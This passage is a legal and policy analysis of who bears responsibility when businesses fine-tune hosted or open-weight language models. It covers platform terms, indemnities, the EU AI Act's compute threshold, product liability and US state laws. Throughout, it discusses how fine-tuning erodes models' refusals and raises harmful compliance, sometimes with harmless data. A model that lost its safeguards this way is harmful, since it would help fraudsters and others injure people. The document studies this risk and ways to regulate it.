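Developers add their own restrictions. The terms for Llama on Azure forbid customers to use the model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, or to allow others to do so. A customer whose derivative model helped an end user make a weapon might breach this condition without meaning to. AWS tells government customers to check the developer's policy before they start, because developers may restrict uses such as policing and automated decisions. Some of these restrictions are absolute, while others require the customer to ask the developer for an exception.

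### Who may suspend the model

AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS or others to liability. A fine-tuned model that helps criminals would probably meet this test, even if the customer didn't know it did so. For specific prohibited content, AWS normally gives the customer two business days to remove it, but can act at once if the content is illegal. Microsoft may, at its sole discretion, withdraw access from customers it considers in breach of its code of conduct.

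Some developers can also intervene. Under its Bedrock terms, Anthropic may suspend customers if it reasonably believes that they or their users have broken its rules. Cohere can require the platform to cut off a customer, usually after giving the customer 14 days to fix the breach. Developers can use these powers only if they learn of the breach, which is harder when they can't access the derivative. AWS may tell a developer how a customer uses the developer's model, but may not share the customer's content.

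These clauses give the platforms and developers a right to suspend access but don't oblige them to use it. The duty falls on the customer, whom AWS requires to suspend an end user's access immediately on learning that the user is violating the rules. This works well against a single abusive user but does less about a derivative model that gives harmful answers to everyone, where withdrawing the model would be the useful step.

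### Legal claims after fine-tuning

An indemnity is a promise to pay if a third party makes a legal claim against the person or company it protects. AI companies often offer their customers one for intellectual property claims. If a novelist sues the insurer because its model reproduced part of a book, the company that gave the indemnity defends the case and pays any damages.

AWS offers this protection against infringement claims for Nova and other Amazon services, but its list doesn't include partner models. Even Nova customers can lose it by fine-tuning, because AWS won't pay if the alleged infringement "would not have occurred but for" the customer's fine-tuning. For example, if a fine-tuned model reproduces a textbook page and the base model does the same when given the same prompt, the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the infringement and AWS should still cover the claim. If the page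 came from the customer's training file, the customer has to pay.

To show this, the customer has to make a comparison with the base model, which is no longer possible once the platform has retired it. So a customer who might need the cover should save some of the base model's answers before then. AWS already covers only customers who keep enough records to show that they qualify.

Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral include similar exceptions in their Bedrock terms. Anthropic's cover doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's modifications, so part of the cover could still apply. Cohere's copyright protection ends if the claim results from any fine-tuning.

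It is less clear whether Microsoft still protects customers who fine-tune a GPT model on Azure. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over the model's output, and it sets four main conditions for open-ended text applications. The customer must include a system message telling the model to avoid infringement, test the application, and turn on two filters, one for protected text and one for attempts to get round the model's rules. None of these conditions concerns fine-tuning, but Microsoft also sets requirements in its Product Terms, the general contract for its services, so meeting the four conditions doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model is covered.

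Fine-tuning can still affect this cover indirectly. A fine-tuned model may follow its system message less reliably, and the customer must address any significant copying found in its tests. A customer who has relaxed the required filters can lose the cover altogether. Microsoft also excludes Early Access Previews from the cover, which may affect the selected customers who can fine-tune GPT-5 in private preview.

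All of these promises concern intellectual property, so they wouldn't help a business whose derivative model gave someone instructions for committing fraud, even if it met every condition. For that kind of harm, the customer usually indemnifies the platform and the developer.

AWS requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims about their use of the service, as far as the law allows. This indemnity has no cap, although the contract limits most other liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. If a business pays $60,000 a year for Bedrock and a fraud victim wins $2 million from AWS because the business's derivative helped the fraudster, the business could owe AWS the full amount. If the business had a claim against AWS over the same service, it could generally recover no more than $60,000.

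The terms for Llama on Microsoft Azure similarly require the customer to cover any third-party claim against Meta that arises from the customer's use of the model, fine-tuned or not.

Mistral's terms differ between the two platforms. On Azure, the customer must cover claims against Mistral that relate to use in breach of the terms. On Bedrock, the customer must also cover any claim that a fine-tuned Mistral model causes and that wouldn't have arisen without the fine-tuning, even if the customer broke no rule. This clause comes closest to dealing with safeguard erosion, but it may rarely apply, because Bedrock's July list of models for fine-tuning included none from Mistral.

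The same test would be hard for a customer to escape after a large loss of refusals. Suppose a Mistral model's harmful compliance rate rose from 7% to 35%, about as much as the rate of Llama 3.1 8B in Asif and Amiri's tests. Even if the derivative fulfilled every request that the base model did, the base model would account for at most

7 / 35 = 20%

of the harmful requests fulfilled. For the other 80% or more, the fine-tuning made the difference.

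Customers also have little basis for a claim against a developer whose model loses its safeguards when fine-tuned. In the August 2025 version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and says the written terms are the parties' entire understanding. Anthropic had said publicly that its fine-tuning method preserved Claude 3 Haiku's low risk of harmful outputs, but under terms like these that statement probably gave customers no contractual right. Mistral accepts some liability on Bedrock. Outside its indemnity, it limits that liability to the lower of the customer's last four months of payments and €10,000. For its open-source models, the limit is the lower of one month's payments and €1,000.

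The table compares the terms for the main models discussed here. In every row, the customer is responsible for checking that the model suits its purpose.

| Model and platform | Customer's rights in the derivative | Who may suspend access | Intellectual property cover after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure | exclusive use | Microsoft | unclear, with no fine-tuning rule among the published conditions |
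| Llama on Azure | exclusive use | Microsoft | none from Meta, and the customer must cover Meta |
| Mistral on Azure | exclusive use, with no claim by Mistral to the customer's changes | Microsoft | none from Mistral for claims arising from the customer's changes |
| gpt-oss and Qwen on Bedrock | exclusive use | AWS | none from AWS |
| Claude on Bedrock | exclusive use | AWS or Anthropic | none from Anthropic for claims arising from the customer's changes |
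| Cohere on Bedrock | exclusive use, with no claim by Cohere to the customer's changes | AWS, if necessary at Cohere's request | none from Cohere for copyright claims caused by fine-tuning |
| Amazon's Nova on Bedrock | exclusive use | AWS | none from AWS for claims caused by fine-tuning |

### Safety reviews before release

Besides their contracts with customers, large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. Microsoft and Amazon made early statements of this kind in 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit.

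Microsoft described capability thresholds that it had set with OpenAI. A model that reached a threshold would go through a review before its first release. The review covered a partner's models, but it would happen before any customer had fine-tuned them. A capability threshold would also be a poor way to detect safeguard erosion, because a model can lose its refusals without gaining any dangerous knowledge.

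Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* statement described how AWS evaluated "our Titan FMs", its own foundation models at the time. An evaluation of Titan provides no evidence about Llama or Claude, let alone a customer's version of them. Both statements predate most of the models that customers can fine-tune today, so they are weak evidence of what the two companies do now.

A developer can assess the risks of later fine-tuning by fine-tuning the model itself before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. If the risks from that version are acceptable, the risks in those two fields should also be acceptable when a customer's fine-tuning accidentally weakens the safeguards. The test does not provide the same assurance about fraud or bad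 medical advice.

Developers can also withhold their strongest models from fine-tuning. Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model that Bedrock customers could fine-tune, was the smallest of its family, and the GPT models on Azure's list are also old. Whatever the companies' reasons, this limits the harm when fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, because weaker models contain less knowledge. Developers of open-weight models can't impose the same limit.

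## When the law treats the customer as the model's provider

Contracts determine how the developer, the platform and the customer share costs, but they don't bind regulators or the people a model harms. The EU and several American states have tests for when a business that changes a model takes on the duties of the model's maker. The EU's main test for models depends on how much computing the change took. An ordinary fine-tuning job falls so far below the threshold that the customer doesn't become the model's provider, even if the job removes most of the model's refusals. Other EU rules, which depend on what the customer uses the model for or whether it injures someone, are more likely to affect a customer.

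### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama, mainly by placing duties on their providers. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another but doesn't say when. The European Commission (2025) proposed an answer that July in guidelines on downstream modifiers, who are people or companies that change a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf.

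A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. If the original model took C operations and the modification took c, the modifier should count as a provider when

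c > C / 3.

Customers often can't find out C. OpenAI hasn't published it for GPT-4.1, for example. If the customer can't reasonably estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed number. For a model with systemic risk, that number is 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For any other model, the number is 10²³ and the limit is about 3.3 × 10²².

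The Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original compute because training on the same file takes more operations on a larger model. A customer with a large model would reach a fixed limit sooner than one who made the same change to a small model.

A customer whom the law treats as the provider must document the modification for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. The documentation would include any safety tests, but the customer doesn't have to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. That requirement applies only to models with systemic risk. If the original model is in that class, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the customer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model with hostile prompts,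 reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

### How firm the threshold is

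The one-third threshold for modifications appears not to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave it in April, and the EU's July amendments to the AI Act did not change the main duties of model providers. The threshold was never in the Act itself, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation, and has said it may do so as the technology and the market change.

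The Commission describes the threshold slightly differently in its guidelines and its FAQ. In the guidelines, one third is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, also treats significant change as the test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. In the FAQ, however, the Commission tells businesses that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

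The difference could matter for a very capable model. If a customer's small fine-tuning job made such a model willing to help with biological weapons, that could be a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission might call the customer a provider under the guidelines. The FAQ seems to rule this out. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

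Who counts as the modifier is also uncertain when a model stays on a platform's machines. The Commission says in a footnote that this depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor when someone fine-tunes through an online service. For the GPT-4.1 job, a regulator could reasonably treat either the insurer or Microsoft, which holds the weights, as the modifier.

If the original provider modifies the model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. The provider must then keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. This reading fits OpenAI's own fine-tuning service better than Azure, where a company other than OpenAI holds the weights.

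According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also published answers on fine-tuned models. These link responsibility to how much the model was modified and to operational control over the resulting system. Operational control could matter a great deal on cloud platforms, but the summary doesn't explain how the Office would weigh it.

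### A worked example

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-4.1. The model has about 70 billion weights, and Meta reports training it on more than 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. For Llama this gives

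C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The insurer has 25,000 claims letters of 400 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and trains on them for three epochs. The model therefore processes 30 million tokens:

c ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.26 × 10¹⁹.

This is roughly 170,000 times below the threshold. To reach it in three epochs, the insurer would need more than 4 billion letters.

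The gap is even wider with LoRA. Training still has to pass information back through the whole model, but it doesn't calculate changes for the frozen weights. This saves about two of the six operations per weight, so the job takes roughly 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/250,000 of the threshold.

The customer can't do the same calculation for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI hasn't published the number of weights, but a generous guess is enough. If the model had 2 trillion weights, the same 30 million tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 1/90 of the lower of the Commission's two substitute limits and less than 1/9,000 of the higher one.

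In *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, AWS tells businesses that they must determine whether fine-tuning makes them a provider, and presents a toolkit that automatically measures the compute and produces records for an audit. The records may be useful, but most customers can answer the question with simple arithmetic.

### Why compute is a poor measure of lost safety

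Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model could have learned, but a poor one to how many refusals it has lost. In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo most of one Llama model's safety training, and a customer could repeat that fine-tuning thousands of times without approaching the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards as an example of what a compute threshold misses. It adds that a company could stop training just below the threshold, or arrange the training so that it needs less compute.

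The same paper also finds problems with other criteria. Regulators could look at the size of the company, but a large company's change isn't necessarily more dangerous than a small one's. They could list certain kinds of modification, but a list wouldn't show how extensive a change was, and new techniques would soon make it outdated.

Another approach is to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses two proposals for judging modifications by the type of intervention or by changes in behaviour, and criticises both for not first defining what counts as the model. This matters on Azure, where a filter surrounds the fine-tuned weights. A large drop in refusals would count as a large change if regulators tested the weights alone, but might hardly show if they tested the weights and filter together.

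A behavioural rule would also need a reliable measurement, but harmful compliance rates can vary widely with the random seed alone. Customers wouldn't know their legal position until training was over, whereas they can estimate compute before they start.

These are good reasons to use the amount of compute to decide who has to write extensive documentation, but weaker reasons to require no behavioural check at all. Regulators could require every customer to compare the fine-tuned model's behaviour with the base model's without making every customer a provider, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such middle category.

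### High-risk uses under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act has no compute threshold. It applies to AI systems, the finished applications that people use, if the Act classes them as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance.

A business becomes the provider of a high-risk system that another company made if it does any of the following:

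- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies the system, so that it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under the Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if the original provider didn't plan for it in its official assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness. Fine-tuning that made a hiring tool less accurate could therefore qualify, however little compute it took. A loss of refusals alone might not qualify if those refusals had nothing to do with the tool's compliance.

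The insurer's letter-writing chatbot probably isn't high-risk. But if the insurer later used it to set health insurance premiums, that change of purpose would make the insurer the system's provider under the third trigger, which doesn't require fine-tuning. A business that builds its own high-risk application around a partner model is the application's provider from the start, independently of Article 25.

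*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that businesses could try to avoid the second trigger by using prompt-tuning, a less visible change that guides a model through its prompts, and arguing that they hadn't substantially modified the system. The effect on users might be the same as with fine-tuning. A regulator who applied the Act's definition carefully should reject the argument, because the definition concerns the result of the change, not the technique.

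The EU postponed these rules in 2026. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a customer who fine-tunes an older hiring tool again in 2028 might lose the exemption.

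The amendment also entitles a new provider to more help from the original one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. A tendency to lose refusals during fine-tuning could well count as a known failure mode. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms could be enough to do that.

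The maker of a model used in a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and technical access the maker will supply. The Act exempts makers of free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not makers of general-purpose models, so Meta can't rely on the exemption for Llama.

### A ban that takes safeguards into account

One new rule depends on whether safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because their provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

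In the preamble to the amendment, the Parliament and Council list refusal training, prompt filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. They consider measures adequate if those measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Regardless of how much compute it used, a business that fine-tunes an image model and sells an app built on it could break this rule if the training removed the model's refusals and no filter replaced them.

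The ban covers only images, video, audio and similar material, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gave written instructions for fraud. Businesses that merely use another company's system are covered only if they use it to make the banned material, and accidental output doesn't count.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives regulators powers, but an injured person who wants compensation needs a different law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

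Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. A patient who took a dangerous dose on the advice of a clinic's chatbot might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a fine-tuned model would not.

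It is also unclear whether bad advice makes the software defective. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a health column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. The ruling applied the old directive, but the new one still distinguishes information from products. A chatbot's maker could argue that the chatbot's answers are information. The patient could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced them, which seems the better argument if fine-tuning damaged a safeguard.

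Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has its own definition of a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

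Safeguard erosion could easily meet the second condition, since a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests is riskier. It is less clear that it meets the first, because a developer that allows fine-tuning expects customers to adapt its model, and researchers have published evidence of safeguard erosion since 2023. The more thoroughly a developer has assessed this risk, the harder it is to call a customer's ordinary fine-tuning job an unforeseen change.

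### Whether hosted fine-tuning is outside the maker's control

Even a substantial modification makes the customer a manufacturer only if it happens outside the original manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a modification is within that control if the original manufacturer makes it, authorises it or consents to it. The original manufacturer also keeps control while it can supply software updates, itself or through another company.

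On this definition, the insurer's GPT-4.1 fine-tuning job looks more like a modification within the manufacturer's control than outside it. OpenAI's model is available for fine-tuning on Azure, and Microsoft screens the file, runs the training, holds the weights and can refuse to deploy the result. If a court agreed, the insurer wouldn't become the manufacturer of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it. The ruling would also weaken OpenAI's defence, because a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control.

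OpenAI could answer that it consented to fine-tuning in general, but not to the insurer's file, which it never saw. In the directive's preamble, legislators say that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. A court might apply the same reasoning to training data. Microsoft would find this harder to argue, since it receives the file and approves the finished model. However, a court would first have to decide that Microsoft counts as a manufacturer.

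When a customer downloads Llama and trains it on its own machines, Meta can't inspect the training, update the customer's copy or switch it off. Meta's licence permits modification, which could count as consent. But this looks much more like a change outside the maker's control than a hosted job does, even though the training file and the loss of safety may be identical. No court has yet had to decide which changes fall outside the maker's control, because the directive doesn't apply to any product until after 9 December.

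The insurer may be liable even if the modification was within OpenAI's control. If the insurer sells or supplies a chatbot under its own name, it can be the chatbot's manufacturer, with the model as a component. The makers of a finished product and of a defective component can both be liable for the whole damage, so the victim can choose whom to sue. No maker can limit its liability to the victim by contract. Indemnities like those in the platforms' terms affect only how the companies later divide the cost among themselves.

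Someone who modifies a product has a defence if the fault lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. This defence fits a language model badly, because every answer depends on the fine-tuned weights. It makes more sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. As with the copyright indemnities, the customer's best evidence would be the base model's answer to the same prompt.

### California and New York

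American state laws on the most powerful models mostly do not regulate customers. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

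A customer doesn't seem to become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model. The definition refers to computing that the person itself has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning on the insurer's few million tokens takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. California therefore places its main duties on companies like OpenAI and has no separate rule for a customer's derivative.

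New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar scope. Neither the version the legislature first passed nor the amended one covers an ordinary fine-tuning customer. The first version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor and legislature then agreed amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

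An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. A fine-tuned version would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In that case, the company that did the fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model covered by the bill.

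Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That criticism resembles the objection to the EU's threshold, although SB 1047, unlike the EU's rule, left the original developer responsible for small modifications.

The table compares the insurer's Llama job of 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations with each limit. The comparison only illustrates scale, because Llama 3.3 70B is too small to be a frontier model under the American laws.

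| Rule | Operations | Times larger than the insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 2,600 |
| EU, one third of Llama 3.3 70B's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 170,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 260,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tuning by a new developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 million |
| SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 7.9 million |

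### American lawsuits over harm

An American injured by a fine-tuned model would more likely rely on general product liability law than on these statutes. The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. If a business had substantially modified an AI system it uses, victims could sue the business as if it were the developer. A court would then have to decide whether a small fine-tuning job with a large effect on refusals counts as a substantial modification.

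The nearest court case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company and Google over the death of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because the mother had plausibly argued that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into the app.

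The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either point. It also didn't involve a customer's fine-tuning job. But the reasoning about components could matter on a cloud platform, because a platform that trains, tests and hosts the derivative model takes a much larger part in building the customer's product than a developer that only publishes weights.

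## Arguments about who should answer for a modified model

Contracts put most of the responsibility for a modified model on the customer, and current law leaves much of the rest undecided. Some writers on AI policy would hold the customer responsible, some the platform and some the developer, while others would divide the duties according to who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Verifiable cases of harm from modified models are scarce, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* acknowledges, so the arguments rest mostly on what each company knows, controls and can afford.

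### Responsibility, accountability and liability

"Answering for" a model can mean being responsible, accountable or liable for it. Responsibility is the task of preventing harm, accountability is the duty to explain and correct what went wrong, and liability is the duty to pay compensation. Suppose the insurer's chatbot helps a stranger write a phishing email. Someone should have tested whether the model still refused such requests, someone has to find the cause, and someone may have to compensate the victim. Different companies may have these duties. Microsoft can investigate best because it holds both the base model and the modified version, even if the insurer ought to pay.

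AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives tort law, the law of civil wrongs, three aims, which are to compensate victims, deter excessive risks and right wrongs. Which company should be liable can depend on the aim. Victims are most likely to be paid if the richest company is liable, but deterrence works best when liability falls on whichever company could have prevented the harm. A proposal in Lawfare goes furthest in separating payment from fault, as it would have the leading AI firms jointly cover catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't afford. A firm could therefore pay for a failure in which it had no part.

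### The case for the customer

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. A customer who fine-tunes a model changes what it will do and how risky it is. Zhang would therefore base liability on control and require customers to take care throughout the process, disclose risks and keep records.

But the customer controls the training data without controlling all its effects. It can't see the developer's safety training, and may unknowingly weaken the model's refusals by training on harmless data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that recording a business as the owner of a deployed system doesn't by itself make the business responsible for layers it can't control.

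Zhang's side can reasonably reply that a customer can check whether the safety training still works without understanding it, by sending the same harmful requests to the original and fine-tuned models. Zhang also wants an objective standard of foreseeability for new capabilities, which would presumably depend on what a competent fine-tuner should have expected. If courts applied such a standard to lost refusals, ignorance would be a poor excuse, because the research on how fine-tuning erodes safeguards is public. That would still be harsh on a small firm whose platform never mentioned the risk.

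The customer also chooses what the model is for. According to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025), Google told the American government that a developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over how people use its model. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that a brokerage is better placed than a model developer to prevent breaches of securities law.

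This reasoning works for harms within the customer's own trade, but the developer knows far more than an insurer does about malware or pathogens. The insurer could reply that it doesn't need such knowledge because it can restrict the chatbot to questions about claims. That is a strong answer for a chatbot with one purpose, but not for a general office assistant that has to handle whatever employees ask.

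*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes holding whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. It favours giving full responsibility to the one party most able to prevent harm, so that companies spend money on prevention instead of on paperwork that clears them of blame. When fine-tuning erodes safeguards, it is unclear who that party is, because the customer knows the use, the developer knows the safety training, and the platform can test the model before and after fine-tuning.

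### The case for the platform

Only the platform has the customer's data, the weights and the traffic for a model trained on its service. It could use all of these to monitor the model, but doing so would conflict with the privacy that platforms sell. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that a duty to monitor modifications could encourage widespread surveillance, for example by requiring companies to store chat logs for long periods. The warning is about developers, but it applies equally to platforms.

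However, a platform can run the most useful check without customer data, by sending its own harmful requests to both the base model and the fine-tuned model and comparing the responses. The privacy objection is much stronger against reading live traffic than against testing the model before release.

A platform might also object that it didn't design the safeguards and can't be expected to maintain them. Its ability to repair them may be limited, but it can still test the fine-tuned model, and if it finds a large loss of refusals, it can warn the customer or withhold the model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), would give companies that host AI models duties similar to those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. These could include moderating content, publishing transparency reports and providing ways to flag harm.

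Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that the platform should be liable even if it was careful. American law imposes this strict liability on activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro sees advanced AI's threat to computer systems as similar and suggests holding the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could claim the whole loss from either.

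Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. Legislatures could extend it. But the comparison with blasting is also much less convincing for an old model that drafts claims letters than for a new one that can break into computer systems. The argument therefore supports strict liability for hosting some models but not for every fine-tuning service.

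### The case for the developer

Developers sell or license models whose refusals can disappear after a little ordinary training. A manufacturer that knows normal use will damage a safety feature seems a natural party to hold liable. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states written by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, including harm from fine-tuned versions of their models. Customers that aren't frontier developers themselves would be exempt, and contracts requiring them to cover the developer's losses would be void. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute objects that such contracts push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model.

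The developer can argue that it never saw the customer's training file and may have no access to the modified model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) reports a general reluctance to hold the makers of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harm, partly because many uses are hard to foresee. But a developer can foresee that safeguards may weaken without foreseeing a specific use, such as a claims chatbot. Before release, it can fine-tune its model on several ordinary datasets and measure how often the model still refuses harmful requests.

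A developer can measure how much safety its model loses in fine-tuning and publish the results. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades responsibility by who made which design choices, and argues that a clear warning can shift some of it to people downstream. On this view, a developer that reported how much safety its model lost after training on 1,000 customer-service conversations would have a better defence than one whose licence merely said that fine-tuning carries risks, because customers could act on the measurement but could do little with the general warning.

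Supporters of developer liability also expect it to produce stronger safeguards. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main rule, and would make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

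Ramakrishnan also warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Customers who fine-tune need that information. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that lets government bodies or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate. Developers might also respond to liability by forbidding fine-tuning altogether, which would preserve the model's refusals but deprive customers of a useful service.

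The institute's bill wouldn't help most victims of a model whose safeguards have eroded. It covers harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage, so someone who lost $5,000 to a phishing email would have to rely on other laws. The institute's summary and the bill itself also differ on which models are covered. The summary limits the bill to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude Llama 3.3 70B. Under the bill itself, the developer must have carried out a training run above that threshold, but the model that caused the harm has to meet a capability test instead. Meta could then be liable for a smaller Llama model if it had trained another model above the threshold.

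### The case for dividing the duties

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them, while the businesses that adapt the models know what they will use them for but often have less technical skill. That suggests giving each duty to whoever can perform it most cheaply.

Suppose n customers fine-tune the same model. Each could develop its own refusal test at a cost of C, or the platform could develop one at a cost of F and run it on every derivative for c. The platform's test is cheaper overall when

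F + n · c < n · C, that is, when n > F / (C − c).

If a platform's test has a fixed cost of $200,000 plus $100 per customer, and each customer would otherwise spend $5,000 on its own test, the platform's test is cheaper once there are 41 customers. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes the same argument about user error in general, that one central change can spare every user from having to take constant care. The platform shouldn't necessarily do all the testing, though, because only an insurer, for example, can tell whether a letter written by its model misstates its policy.

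Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, that the customer test the derivative in its intended setting, and that everyone take the precautions that are reasonable for the control they have. They also propose a middle category, which the European Commission's guidelines lack. A customer who substantially changed a model's risks would have to evaluate those risks before release, but would not take on all of a model provider's duties. A customer who made a minor change could document it and skip the testing.

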